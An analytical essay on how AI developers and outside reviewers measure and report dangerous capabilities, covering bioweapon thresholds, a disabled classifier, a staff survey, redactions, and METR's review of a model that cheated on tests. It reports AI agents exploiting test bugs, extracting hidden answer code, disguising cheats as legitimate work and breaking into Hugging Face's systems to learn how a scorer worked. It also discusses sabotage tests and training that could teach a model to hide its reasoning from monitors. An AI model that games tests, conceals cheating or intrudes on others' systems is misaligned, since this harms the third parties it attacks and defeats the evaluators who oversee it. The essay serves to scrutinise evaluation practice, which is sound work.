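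The participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model, which weakens even the favorable reading. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the conclusion.

### What a reader could not check

Anthropic did not publish the task text, the rubric, the plans or the threat analysis behind the threshold. It also left out the exact size of each group, the participants' qualifications and how it assigned people to groups. It did not report how many graders marked each plan, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which plans came from people with access to Claude.

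Anthropic can easily defend withholding the rubric and the plans, since the rubric alone would give an attacker a checklist. Withholding details about the groups and graders is harder to defend, because they contain no biology and would fit in a paragraph. They also affect how to interpret the result. If the participants were doctoral students in virology, for example, the trial tested a different threat from the one ASL-3 describes. Graders who knew which plans came from the Claude group might have marked them more generously or more harshly.

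Anthropic could have published an outline of how it derived the threshold, with its rough assumptions about how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would succeed unaided and how much added risk it would accept. A full derivation might reveal which steps Anthropic considers the main obstacles for attackers. Under STREAM's threshold criterion, which came out three months later, developers should give this kind of explanation.

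Anthropic said in the card that it considered some thresholds and results too sensitive to publish. It shared its complete assessment with the outside organizations that tested the models before release, but the public did not learn whether any of them had checked the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that developers in general published too little about their biological tests, other than standard benchmarks, for outsiders to interpret the results.

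### The case against the 2025 reports

A broader criticism in 2025, aimed partly at the Claude 4 card, was that the test results developers published mostly did not support their safety claims. The argument starts from the fact that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all relied on these tests to defend their releases, which makes it fair to ask whether the results support that defense.

Critics then pointed out that many of the results looked strong. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biological tests, and OpenAI itself wrote that the fourth was close to its ceiling. Similarly, the Claude 4 card reports a pair of long virology tasks for which Anthropic set a threshold of 50% for ruling the capability out and 80% for treating it as present. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on the first task, counting the best of five attempts, and 63.5% on the second, counting success in any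 of five. Both scores fall between the two thresholds, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic was trying to rule out dangerous capabilities, so the relevant threshold was 50%, but in discussing the results it wrote only that Sonnet 4 remained below the 80% threshold.

The tests are much easier than a real attack. A model can do well on tasks that take a few hours and still be of little use in a project that takes months, where it would have to remember what had happened and learn from failures, so a high score is not a reason to panic. But this applies equally to both models, so it cannot explain why Anthropic could rule out dangerous capabilities in Sonnet 4 but not in Opus 4.

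The main criticism is that the companies did not explain how they drew reassuring conclusions from strong results or, as Reed and colleagues also found, what results would have changed their minds. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models did not solve professional-level hacking challenges often enough to be dangerous. Its research agent, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage it would have considered dangerous.

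Anthropic did better than the other developers by publishing thresholds for most of its biological tests, but critics called two of them absurd, those for the acquisition trial and the 33-question test on biological weapons. To reach the threshold on the 33-question test, a model had to match or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, and Anthropic concluded that they were well below the threshold of concern. Yet an ordinary expert would match or beat a typical colleague on only about half the questions, 16 or 17, and so would also have fallen well below the threshold. Anthropic itself considered the test's human grading unreliable.

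The criticism's remaining premise is that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. On a set of AI research tasks, one of Anthropic's older models scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and had scored 0.51 in METR's, though Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

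This premise is weaker for the acquisition trial because participants had two days to work with a model that would not refuse, as well as tools for searching the literature. The main doubt about elicitation concerns the early snapshot of Sonnet 4.

The most important reply to the critics is that Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the ASL-3 capability in Opus 4 and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The critics doubted that test results changed companies' safeguards much in practice, and Opus 4 is a counterexample. The criticism holds for Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developers relied on the tests to show that the models did not need stronger protection. For Opus 4, it shows only that the results were hard to interpret, as Anthropic agreed.

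A precaution of this kind also makes the threshold less important. If a developer protects a model as though it were dangerous, whether the safeguards work and are switched on matters much more than whether the model's uplift ratio is 2.5 or 3.5.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and replaced the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds for weapons with CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July.

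CB-1, the level for known weapons, is close to the old ASL-3 definition without the nuclear and radiological part. CB-2, the level for novel weapons, covers those with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. To cross CB-2, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, whom Anthropic defines as the world's top specialists, perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic assumes the attackers are a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and scientists with recent doctorates from leading programs. Its baseline for comparison is a world that has only the AI models of 2023.

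These definitions are more precise than many, but neither contains a score. In the same policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, and admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

The verdicts of 2026 reflect this approach. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was the first Anthropic assessed under the new policy, with less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk. A companion summary, *CB Threat Models*, gives the verdict that the model had probably crossed CB-1, because it could save even experts substantial time with specific, actionable information and could combine knowledge from different fields.

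Later verdicts relied partly on comparisons with other models. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as "limited" but uncertain. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. Comparison saves a lot of testing and is reasonable when the new model is clearly weaker, but any mistake in the verdict on the earlier model carries over to the new one.

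Anthropic's closest decision was on Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. It judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers.

That phrase matters because the definition of CB-2 changed. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" such attackers, but now requires a model to substitute for the experts. Under the older wording, Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 comes very close to saying that the model met the threshold.

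There is a reasonable case for the new wording, because almost any good research tool "significantly helps" a team of trained biologists, so the old threshold might have covered models that added little danger. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new version covers only one way a model could make novel weapons easier to develop. He also expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a release is pending.

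### The filters that were off

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which assesses the danger from all its models together. The chemical and biological part includes a disclosure that affects the argument about precaution.

The main safeguard Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. Constantin reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so nobody received an alert.

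After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to try to break the safeguards, and 62 from neither group.

Anthropic later made its February verdict on known weapons less favorable. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that concentrates on the cybersecurity parts, the new rating is still no higher than "low". Anthropic changed the verdict because the protection had a hole in it from the month it was introduced. No capability test played a part, and the models were as capable as Anthropic had thought. Readers of the 2025 system card who accepted the protection as an answer to the uncertain trial had no way to check it, and Anthropic did not know about the hole either.

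The report discloses more than the 2025 card about how Anthropic thinks about probability. According to Mowshowitz, the company breaks a catastrophe from a novel weapon into three steps. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to develop one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Its overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

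Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1 in 500. The overall estimates are ten times higher at both ends, which would make sense if Anthropic assumed about ten groups capable of trying. Mowshowitz considers the chance of use far too low, given the history of laboratory accidents, and argues that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. Readers could not have disputed the 2.8 threshold in this way in 2025, because Anthropic published it without the inputs.

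### Expert judgment in place of a number

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's decision now rests mainly on experts' opinions of what a model can do. Its reports still give models' scores on biological tests, often next to the scores of human experts, and its policy's threshold for automated AI research includes a numerical criterion, a doubling of the pace of progress.

The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, depended mostly on experts who worked with the model and found it lacking in strategic judgment, original ideas and a sense of its own reliability. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed with the verdict, but estimated that fewer than ten experts may have been involved, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also questioned how well one automated test, on modeling and designing RNA sequences, drew out the model's abilities. Human participants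 had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (units of text), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources.

There are good reasons for relying on judgment. The 2.8 threshold was less exact than it looked, because it came from an unpublished analysis and was applied to a ratio that depended on how Deloitte awarded points. An expert may learn more from watching a model make a basic strategic mistake than from any such ratio. Mowshowitz makes a related point about an uplift of 1.42 that the August report cites from a study of 2025 models. He expects AI to speed up nearly all intellectual work by a similar factor, and worries more about much larger speedups, or about people doing things they could not otherwise do at all. A ratio is a poor measure of that last case, because it is undefined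 when the success rate without AI is zero.

Outsiders can check numerical results more easily than expert judgments. A reader of the 2025 card could work out from a few published numbers, without any hazardous information, that the danger threshold was out of reach, that the uncertainty range included the rule-out threshold, and that Anthropic had departed from its own rule. When a developer reports that three experts found a model's advice unimpressive, readers can't do similar calculations. They can ask who the experts were, how long they spent and whether they disagreed, but to check the judgment itself, other experts would have to use the same model without its safeguards or read the same conversations.

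Only the developer can arrange that. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review, and METR (2026) has reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. The trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested a review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not.

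## Anthropic's staff survey on automated research, as METR saw it

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not automate AI research. It based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. This is a rare case in which readers can compare what a developer published about its evidence with what it showed a reviewer in confidence.

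Anthropic sees several dangers in automated research. Very fast progress in a field such as cyberwarfare could give one country a sudden lead over the rest, and a model with dangerous goals could do great harm while running the research. Automating AI research could speed up progress further and bring about the other dangers sooner. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low" because it believed the model was not capable enough.

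### What the public could read

By February, Anthropic's automated tests no longer supported this belief very well. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of machine-learning problems. On another set, made up of small versions of real research projects, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic could use the test to rule the capability out. The test's designer had chosen that threshold to match the performance of an entry-level researcher.

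Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that, with better tools and scaffolding, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. They noted that it could not manage a vague, week-long task on its own and did not know enough about the organization to set priorities.

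The question was sensible because a model that cannot replace the most junior researchers cannot replace the whole research staff, so a confident "no" would have been strong evidence. Anthropic also included infrastructure and maintenance staff to make the sample more representative.

The separate system card for Opus 4.6 reported that five of the 16 respondents had at first thought the model could meet the threshold. Three had answered that a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five again and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. The count therefore fell to zero, and the Risk Report included only that final figure.

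### What METR learned

Anthropic gave METR a private document with the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI progress. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR said the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

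METR grades each problem it finds. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion, and a "significant" one adds real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the conclusion.

| Detail of the survey | Where METR found it | METR's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Only 16 people answered | Risk Report | Minor |
| Anthropic contacted five of them again | System card | Minor |
| The lowest available answer was a chance below 50% | Private material | Significant |
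| The title and wording pointed toward a low-risk answer | Private material | Minor |
| One person never directly answered the question | Private material | Significant |
| The question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding | Private material | Minor |

METR published two versions of its review. It omitted its discussion of the missing answer and the word "modest" from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct both in the Risk Report. METR (2026) recommends the original version, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

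The most damaging detail is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, each would have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The result would have been the same if they had all put the chance at 0.1%, yet a 40% chance is nowhere near "very low". Readers of the Risk Report knew that the question used a 50% cutoff, but not that respondents had no way to indicate a lower chance. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

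The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3, in or out. The threshold was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Employees knew that a high answer could mean stricter requirements for their own company. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents saw what Anthropic expected before they answered. METR thinks the framing plausibly made low answers somewhat more likely, though it does not object to telling people what a survey is for.

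Contacting people again is a reasonable way to clear up a misunderstanding, but Anthropic did it only with those whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the count of worrying answers but not raise it. Some of the other 11 could have misread the question too, in the opposite direction. Employees may also feel more pressure in a conversation than when filling in a form. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

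One of the five never directly said that the model had not met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a "no". METR more accurately reports that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. The difference is small, since at most one person in 16 would have believed the model met the threshold. It still matters because Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one in its main piece of evidence, and no reader could have noticed.

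The size of the sample matters less, because a survey of 500 people with the same lowest answer would have had the same basic problem. But a sample of 16 can also miss a minority view. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and 17% of its technical staff thought the model met the threshold, there would have been about a one in 20 chance that the sample included none of them.

Without the word "modest", the result looked a little stronger than it was. Respondents judged what the model could do with modest improvements to its scaffolding, so they could answer "unlikely" and still believe a big engineering effort would succeed.

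METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, a concern that a better questionnaire would not have removed. It bases this doubt on its randomized trials of how AI affected software developers' productivity. The survey gives some reason to share the doubt. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Different jobs may explain part of that range, but it is very wide for 16 people at one company. Some respondents had used earlier versions of the model rather than the final one.

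### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR did not consider it enough. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original Risk Report.

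Part of METR's evidence came from months of public use, so Anthropic did not have it when deciding to release the model. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this in its report. Public use is also better evidence about some dangers than others. For example, customers might see no sign of it if a model were speeding up research inside Anthropic.

According to METR, even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed that AI would automate AI research first. METR thinks this is probably true but wants an explicit argument, for example one that compares models with experts in several fields. Anthropic also assumed that the danger begins with full automation. METR's counterexample is an AI that does all the engineering, runs experiments and analyzes results while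 humans choose the direction of research. Progress could then become much faster even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

The second gap seems more serious, because Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria. A model could do a large share of the work by handling such tasks and still fail the survey's test of replacing a whole person.

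### Redactions in the sabotage reports

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acting on its own damages safety research, training data or important decisions, and so contributes to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Opus 4.6. Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

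For these reviews, METR read the passages that Anthropic blacked out in the public versions. It considered how much Anthropic hid, whether the stated reasons were correct, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

In 2025, Anthropic redacted technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. It said this was to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed with both reasons and thought publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, and might even have done some harm.

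Only a few of these redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. They concerned the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1, and the increase in "effective compute" behind Opus 4. Effective compute is the computing a developer would need to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The redacted information helped METR judge whether a new model might be dramatically more capable than an older one. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep it private but asked the company to describe publicly what it covered, which Anthropic did. METR could not verify the effective compute estimates directly.

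The March 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, but agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic made the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have also cited operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without improving the public's understanding much, though Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little downside.

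METR's judgment of the redactions is fairly reassuring, but it covers only text that Anthropic wrote and then blacked out. Anthropic also privately told METR things that were never in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them. One concerned SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic said its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's score, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

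The staff survey had a more serious version of the same problem. METR found no redactions to assess in the section on automated research, yet Anthropic had left out the survey's wording, the answer options and the missing response. Readers can see where text has been blacked out, but a summary that omits an inconvenient detail looks complete to them.

METR criticized the survey in March, before it had the questions. It doubted that a small staff survey would reliably detect worrying new abilities, and recommended more rigorous tests, which it thought were still feasible. It was also very unsure how much the follow-up conversations had pressured the five employees. The private summaries later eased that concern, but METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered.

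### The terms of the review, and what it could miss

METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review of the automated research section before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if it did, but Anthropic removed nothing. In the March sabotage review, METR had reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6, and wrote that the change did not affect any major conclusion.

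Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic let METR speak publicly about the reviews while they were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish the conclusion that its evidence was inadequate, which suggests that it did not use the veto to suppress criticism in this case. But a company could use such a right to block a much more damaging review, and reviewers know this when they write.

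The larger limit is that METR depended on Anthropic for most of its private information. When it released the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust and that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

METR had tried to reduce this dependence in 2025. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers so they could object to anything false. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. That person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's. A single interview would reveal a widely known falsehood, but probably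 not one that only a few people knew about.

The checklist helped uncover an apparently honest mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep unwanted thoughts out of its reasoning, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate and report what it found.

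### The policy's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for redactions and outside reviews. Under version 3.4, Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum. Possible reasons for them include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and aims to give a short reason. It must also share the full report with at least 200 employees. Until July, it had to share the full report with all staff who have regular clearance. Those staff now receive a version with minimal redactions.

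An outside review is mandatory only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the pace of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to automation.
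- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that the redactions remove so much important information that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

Anthropic's leaders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, decide whether a report is significantly redacted. The definition of "significantly redacted" counts only information that Anthropic redacted, so omitting the survey's answer options would not have triggered a review, even for a much more capable model.

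Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. It must approve the reviewers, who need relevant expertise and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff.

The rules for these reviews are stricter than the terms METR accepted. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review, so Anthropic would have no general veto. They receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. That may be difficult, since METR took 52 days to review the automated research section, from March 6 until it delivered the final versions on April 27. By then, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor METR's review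 covered.

### The August report

Although the trust did not request a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic included one by Claude. Claude can point out weak arguments, but it is not a disinterested outsider. Constantin reports that Claude had also read about an incident that Anthropic redacted.

An outside review would have been more useful in August than in February, because the evidence on automated research had become less reassuring. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic saw signs that its models were improving faster at automated research. Constantin adds that the company's research had sped up significantly, though it had not yet doubled in speed, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

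The report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used that model for months without signs of trouble. Model 2 will have no record of public use, and outsiders can test it only if Anthropic gives them access.

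## Models that cheat on tests, and whether they should know the scoring

Outside evaluators with access to a model may still not get a usable result. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the model's unedited written reasoning, and METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete. In a post of June 26, METR (2026) gave three estimates, the highest more than 20 times the lowest, and considered none of them robust. All three came from the same runs and differed only in how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

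METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes.

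According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. AIgazine identifies the method as logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the curve has this form:

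P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a quarter of its horizon and 20% of tasks that take four times its horizon.

This works well when the horizon lies within the range of task lengths, because the model mostly succeeds on the short tasks and mostly fails on the long ones. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350.

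If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, and small differences in the success rate change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose the longest tasks in a hypothetical test take 16 hours and success falls slowly with length (b = 0.3). A model that completes 60% of the 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 62 hours, while one that completes 70% has a horizon of about 270 hours.

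### Three horizons from the same runs

METR normally counts cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol it also published the results of two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer notes that the first figure is close to the one for Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

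A hypothetical example shows how the results can differ so much. In it, a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths and cheats more often on the longer tasks.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
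| 32 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The success rate falls to 50% at a task length of eight hours under the first rule and 32 hours under the second. Under the third rule it never falls that low, so any horizon would be an extrapolation. The 32-hour figure is fragile because only two runs remain at that length. METR had a worse shortage, with no data for several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the cheating runs.

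Each rule rests on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task properly. Counting it as success is right only if the model could have done the task properly every time it cheated. Discarding the runs with cheating is right only if the model would have succeeded in them about as often as in its honest runs on similar tasks, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

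METR's usual rule makes sense for comparing models, because it gives no credit for cheating. But a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs to know how capable the model might be, and the lowest of the three figures is the least cautious estimate of that. The interval of 5 to 40 hours does not account for this problem, because it covers only the uncertainty under one scoring rule. If METR had published just the first row, readers could not have seen how much the result depended on the choice of rule.

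METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers therefore have only part of the evidence for the conclusion. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that the company's review did not change any conclusion.

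### How many attempts count

A verdict can also depend on how many attempts a model gets, as in the invented test of laboratory protocols. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives both the number of successes and the number of attempts. Its test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

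Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

Whether 3 in 10 is a high or a low success rate depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

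1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, this gives about 66% for three attempts (1 − 0.7³) and 97% for ten.

The choice of figure should depend on whether the attacker can try repeatedly. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for triggering alerts. An attacker could make many attempts on a real network like that, but on a well-defended one the first failure might alert the security staff, so the single-attempt figure would be more relevant.

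The formula also gives little information about other networks. Suppose 30% of networks have a weakness that the model always finds, and the rest have none it can find. The model would succeed in 30% of attempts overall, but ten attempts on the same network would be no better than one.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of p. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of success within three attempts could be anywhere from 19% to 96%. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If two equally good models made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, their success counts would still differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version's results on AISI's second simulated attack are stronger evidence of improvement,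 because it finished that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished it before.

The computing budget has a similar effect to the number of attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit.

If a developer reports that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, readers can estimate its chance of succeeding within any other number of attempts, and how uncertain that estimate is. They can't do this if they are told only that it "succeeded within ten attempts", because the success rate might have been 10% or 90%. Publishing the number of successes, the number of attempts and the budget gives an attacker nothing useful.

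### What the Hugging Face agents were looking for

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers.

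The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program by using one specified flaw. It is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited, so the test includes some impossible tasks, which its designers estimate make up about 30% to 40% of the total. Many agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score.

METR assessed motive from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 were also looking for solutions or for records of other agents' work. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for around 30%. These figures are uncertain because METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents classify the reasoning and did not have time to check the results closely. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the breach, responsible for about 5% of the activity. It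 is plausible that the scorer was the more common main motive, since an answer is of little use to an agent that expects the scorer to reject it.

From the published paper on ExploitGym, the agents concluded that the scorer would read through their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had found a cheat that worked for every task. They then spent days trying to make it look legitimate. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were worried about, and its scorer would have accepted the cheat.

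Human readers of the ExploitGym paper would have made the same mistake about OpenAI's scores. Without knowing that OpenAI had departed from the test designers' recommended method, they might have taken a high score as proof that a model could exploit the specified flaws, when OpenAI's scorer could not distinguish exploiting a flaw from cheating. This is a practical reason for STREAM's requirement that developers report any such departure.

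### If the agents had known

Agents that knew exactly how the scorer worked would have had no reason to search for it elsewhere, but they would also have known that their cheat worked. They could have submitted it at once, and OpenAI might have had a large set of false successes instead of a break-in.

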